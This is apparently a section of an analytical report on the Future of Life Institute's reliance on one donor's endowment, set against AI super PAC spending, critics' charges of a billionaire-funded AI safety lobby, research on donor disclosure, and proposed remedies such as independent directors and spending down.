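Groups and individual donors on the safety side had spent about $48 million by mid-October, according to International Business Times' *AI Safety Advocates Are Spending Tens of Millions* (2026). Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million by then, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, a newsletter published by Tarbell, which FLI has funded, but the $28.4 million figure comes from the super PAC's own disclosures.

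Those disclosures also show that an announced total can be far larger than the sums super PACs report. Leading the Future's network said it had raised $140 million, but by mid-October its super PACs had spent $28.4 million on races and had a little over $20 million left. The larger figure included affiliated nonprofits, which report their spending differently, and may have included pledges. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI staff.

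### Comparing an endowment with a campaign budget

Comparing what FLI and the AI super PACs spend over a similar period is fairer than comparing the sums they raised. FLI spent $63.6 million in 2024 and 2025 together, including its grants, while all AI super PACs spent $79 million in the 2026 election cycle. Buterin's $665 million gift was more than six times the $100 million with which Leading the Future launched, but the gift's proceeds were less than its booked value, and FLI gave away most of them in 2022. An organization also draws on an endowment over many years, whereas a super PAC raises money to spend before an election.

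The endowment may not last as long as endowments usually do. Lightcone appears to have held about $174 million at the end of 2024 and gave FLI $45.2 million, or 26% of that, the next year. Without investment gains or new donations, the $174 million would cover grants of that size for less than four years. Universities that want their endowments to last indefinitely usually spend around 5% a year.

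For now, though, FLI's funding is more secure than that of Leading the Future, which reported no new donations in the quarter before the election. A spokesman for Conway said Conway regretted contributing.

Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, as much as the spending test would allow FLI to spend on lobbying in eight years. FLI could not legally have spent any money for or against him.

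## Whether one donor's money strengthens or discredits the cause

The Future of Life Institute answers critics of its reliance on a single gift by saying that the gift means it doesn't have to rely on AI companies, whose donations it refuses. That claim got something close to a test in November 2026, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

### Independence from AI companies

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized a public attack on the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors and staff. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They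 include FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, reported that month that some groups privately backed the statement but feared losing funding if they signed. If his report is right, it is strong evidence for FLI's position. But Hendrycks was describing other people's motives secondhand, and his organization was behind the campaign. A group that found the statement too harsh might have blamed its funders to be polite. The center itself signed, although it had taken millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023.

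The fear is plausible, given where the field's money comes from. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has directed about $7 billion to various causes, mostly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic executives and a likely channel for the fortunes that share sales at Anthropic and OpenAI will create. Coefficient co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, which discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. The Next Web argued that independent scrutiny of AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". None of this shows that Coefficient has ever punished a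 grantee for criticizing Anthropic.

FLI is not fully independent of AI companies, even if it turns down their donations, because one of its directors, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Tallinn is also the only donor who FLI says influences its positions.

The investment has not obviously made FLI more lenient. For its summer 2025 AI Safety Index, outside experts graded seven companies. Anthropic came first with only a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to control superhuman AI.

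### Who decides which risks matter

FLI's 2023 pause letter cited a paper co-written by the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell. She objected that the letter asserted "a set of priorities and a narrative on AI" that served FLI's supporters, and said that ignoring the harms AI was already causing was a privilege some people don't have.

Press coverage of the letter, relying on the EU's lobbying register, described FLI as funded mainly by the Musk Foundation. So people who suspected a rich donor of steering FLI often focused on Musk, even though Buterin's gift, made almost two years earlier, was far larger than anything Musk had given.

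Buterin is an unlikely person to blame, since he has no role in FLI's decisions and publicly objected to its strategy in 2026. But a large gift can redirect a movement even after the donor has stepped aside, as has happened before.

In the early 1920s the NAACP, the largest Black civil rights organization in the United States, put much of its effort into fighting lynching and mob violence. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Megan Ming Francis uses the organization's correspondence to trace how the American Fund for Public Service, a funder whose money the NAACP needed, helped turn it toward education. The NAACP's legal work came to center on segregated schools, which eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. Francis calls this process "movement capture". She argues that people outside the movement had too much say in choosing its cause, which can be true even if school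 desegregation was a good one.

The fund is usually called the Garland Fund, after Charles Garland, a young man who inherited about $1 million and did not want it. He left the grants to a board of activists, so the pressure Francis describes came from the directors rather than the donor. One director, James Weldon Johnson, also led the NAACP, so the NAACP probably had some influence on the fund too.

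FLI now resembles the Garland Fund more than the NAACP, because most of its 2025 spending went to grants. Any youth group or newsroom that wants a grant has a reason to care about what FLI's directors care about. Keeping Buterin out of the decisions answers the complaint that a crypto billionaire sets the agenda, but not the complaint that a handful of people with a very large sum set it.

Researchers can test part of Mitchell's worry about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more to begin with. This is good evidence about public concern, but weaker evidence about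 grant budgets or a legislature's calendar, where money and time spent on one risk are unavailable for another.

### The charge of a billionaire-funded lobby

Some opponents of regulation point to the donors to dismiss the cause. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", Fortune (2025) reported. He relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors: Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX crypto exchange. Sacks had also accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to 404 Media.

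More officials criticized effective altruism in September 2026. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries called the movement's ideology "dangerous", according to Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026).

The largest figure in circulation comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project. The report describes a network of donors centered on Moskovitz and Anthropic, and includes FLI among the network's "front groups". The group's president, Buzzetti, describes the same figures differently in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, quotes and criticizes a New York Post article that also describes them differently.

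| Figure | Report's summary | Press release | New York Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.9 billion | Money the donors have "deployed" | "$6 billion" spent on Democrats and left-wing causes | Money the donors have spent |
| $37.8 billion | Further public commitments by the donors | "$40 billion" pledged by Anthropic's founders | Further public pledges |
| $611 million | Political giving | Not mentioned | Gifts to candidates, dark-money groups and AI safety organizations |
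| 99.8% | Share of that political giving that went to Democrats | Share of political donations by Anthropic's founders, board and staff that went to Democrats | Share of the candidates who are Democrats |

About 86% of the $43.7 billion has not been given yet. Much of that is shares that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away, so its value will depend on the price when they sell, as it did with Buterin's tokens, though the market for Anthropic shares should be far deeper. Of the $5.9 billion already spent, $3.9 billion is grants from Coefficient Giving. A lot of Coefficient's money has gone to global health, including malaria prevention, rather than to AI policy or support for Democrats.

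FLI fits badly into this network because its fortune came from a memecoin, it refuses Anthropic's money, and its chair has signed a statement calling the company unsafe. The narrower claim that a few rich people pay for much of the work on AI risk is correct.

The other side also has wealthy backers. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, complained to the Post about a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". The Post article did not mention that Build American AI is connected to the super PAC Leading the Future and its billionaire backers. A marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. According to the blog post, the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute, a group overseen by Trump's former chief of staff.

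In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets against AI safety advocates and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Each spiked in September 2026, after a former Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that drew 173 million views. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to the White House, industry political groups or Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of those groups. Other heavy posters had no known industry ties. Because Johnston chose accounts that were already promoting the attacks, the sample cannot show how much of the criticism was independent. Johnston also concedes that well-funded safety groups deserve skepticism.

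AI safety groups cannot rebut the charge of donor influence by pointing out that their accusers also have billionaire backers. A better reply is that many people without such funding hold the same view. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Critics could object that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has received grants from Open Philanthropy, though a funder could influence the questions more easily than the answers.

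### What people do with information about donors

Political scientists have run experiments, mostly with election ads, on whether the charge works, regardless of whether it is fair.

For *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed 1,213 people a real attack ad from Missouri's 2010 Senate race. According to Raw Story's summary of the results (2013), the ad was less effective when viewers then saw a list of the sponsor's top five donors and what each gave. A news article naming the donors had no apparent effect. An article reporting that the donors were secret reduced the ad's effectiveness more than the list did.

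In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) used a fictional ad and varied whether the group behind it had small or large donors. An unknown group's ad worked better than a candidate's, but disclosing the donors removed the advantage. Groups with small donors did no better than groups with large ones, which counts against the idea that grassroots funding makes a group more credible.

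The two teams then worked together on *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (Dowling, Fowler and colleagues, 2016). They showed 2,020 online participants an ad attacking an invented state senator, with different disclaimers at the end. The senator's rating fell by more than one point on a five-point scale in every version. It fell somewhat less when the disclaimer named million-dollar donors, but the difference from an ad with no disclaimer was not statistically significant. Stating that the group does not disclose its donors made little difference, which fits poorly with the 2013 result about secrecy. Perhaps a short disclaimer is easier to ignore than a whole article.

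An experiment on policy issues is more relevant to FLI, which does not run election ads. In *Ads and Editorials*, Lesenyie (2024) showed 327 students real ads about California ballot measures, some of which named a major funder that students were expected to trust. Some students first read a newspaper editorial taking the opposite side. The editorial changed support for the measure in every case, while naming the funder had small and inconsistent effects. Experiments with a single ad probably overstate how much people care who paid, since real voters hear from both sides.

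These results apply best to FLI's advertising for the Pro-Human AI Declaration. They apply less well to its work with legislators, who meet the same groups repeatedly and have staff to look up who funds them. In an experiment described by Science 2.0, civil servants in British Columbia gave more credence to academic reports than to reports from advocacy groups. An advocacy group like FLI may therefore start at a disadvantage with officials, regardless of who funds it.

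People wonder what a corporate funder wants in return, but it is hard to portray Buterin as buying a policy that he has publicly criticized.

### Has there been a backlash?

Buterin warned in March 2026 that political campaigns with large pools of money can cause backlashes. There has been a backlash among officials and industry donors, but AI companies and their investors had commercial reasons to fight regulation regardless of who funded its supporters.

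The public has not turned against regulation. In a Pew Research Center report from April 2025, 58% of American adults were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Gallup found the same year that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. In a September 2026 Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The three polls used different questions, so they can't show a trend, but none looks like a backlash against safety advocates. Forlini has the impression that anti-AI feeling grew after officials began attacking effective altruism.

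Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that Johnston cites, found that the issue gained more public attention in a single week of September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, than in the previous year. No donor paid for that resignation. The finding counts against Sacks's theory that money manufactured the public's distrust, and it also suggests that donors' spending had drawn less attention to the issue than the resignation did.

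Polls of the general public could miss a backlash among legislators. Republicans who come to see AI safety as a Democratic donors' project might vote against bills that their own voters like.

### Is one source of money safe?

Nonprofit managers often hear that they should diversify their income. Hung and Hager's *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health* (2019) combined 258 estimates from 40 studies and found that diversified nonprofits were in only slightly better financial health. Foster and Fine's *How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (2007) studied the 144 American nonprofits, excluding hospitals and universities, that had been founded since 1970 and had reached $50 million in annual revenue. Most had grown by concentrating on one type of funder, such as government.

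The findings are compatible. Foster and Fine studied only successes, so their 144 nonprofits don't include any that relied on one type of funder and failed. Concentrated funding may help a few organizations become very large and still be a slight risk for the average one.

Neither study says much about depending on a single donor. Researchers commonly measure diversification as

*D* = 1 − Σ *s*²,

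where each *s* is the share of revenue from one type of source, such as donations, fees or investments. A charity that gets half its money from donations and half from fees scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5. A charity that lives entirely on donations scores zero, whether the money comes from 100,000 people or from Lightcone.

The usual danger with a single donor is that the donor stops giving. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the staff of its charitable Future Fund resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honor many of its promised grants. Buterin's gift to FLI does not carry this risk, because he handed it all over at the start. FLI is exposed to the markets instead, as its losses in 2022 showed. It has also let its fundraising lapse and would have to start again if Lightcone's money ran out.

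### Proposed remedies

Disclosure mainly answers the credibility argument. According to On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025), only 35% of the North American think tanks in its survey disclose their funding sources, against 67% in Asia. Many of the leading American ones disclose only some details, for example by leaving out amounts. FLI's website does roughly the same by naming Buterin without a figure, which FLI could fix by adding a sentence that states the amount.

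A donor disclosure law might not help. The Quincy Institute wants Congress to make nonprofits that try to influence policy name their corporate and government donors above $10,000, which would not cover an individual like Buterin. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What Social Science Tells Us About Forced Donor Disclosure* quotes two legal scholars who consider mandated disclosure perhaps the "least successful regulatory technique in American law". Transparify supports disclosure, but its *Citizens Demand Think Tank Transparency, Too* describes openness as necessary but not sufficient for trust, and reports a survey in which only a fifth of Americans trusted think tanks.

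Independent directors would answer the agenda-setting argument, and could also handle conflicts of interest such as Tallinn's stake in Anthropic. Independent Sector, an association of American nonprofits, recommends that about two-thirds of a charity's board be independent. FLI counted two of its five directors as independent in 2024, so it would have to add four more to reach that share without replacing anyone. Even one independent director would matter if that person sat on Lightcone's board, had no role at FLI and could persuade the other Lightcone directors to deny FLI money.

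More donors would make FLI's income more stable and give it some proof of public support. But raising even a third of its 2025 spending from donors other than Lightcone would take $15.4 million, about 418 times what those donors gave that year. The largest new pool of money for AI safety is likely to come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. FLI could diversify quickly by courting those shareholders, but it would give up the independence it values most.

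The last proposal is to spend the money down. Julius Rosenwald, the Sears executive who helped build thousands of schools for Black children in the South, distrusted permanent endowments and required his foundation to spend everything within 25 years of his death. Spending down limits how long a small board can steer a movement with one person's fortune. It also suits people who expect the most important decisions about AI to come soon, since money saved for 2040 would arrive too late. Once the money was gone, FLI would have to persuade new donors or shrink. At Lightcone's recent pace, that could happen within a few years.
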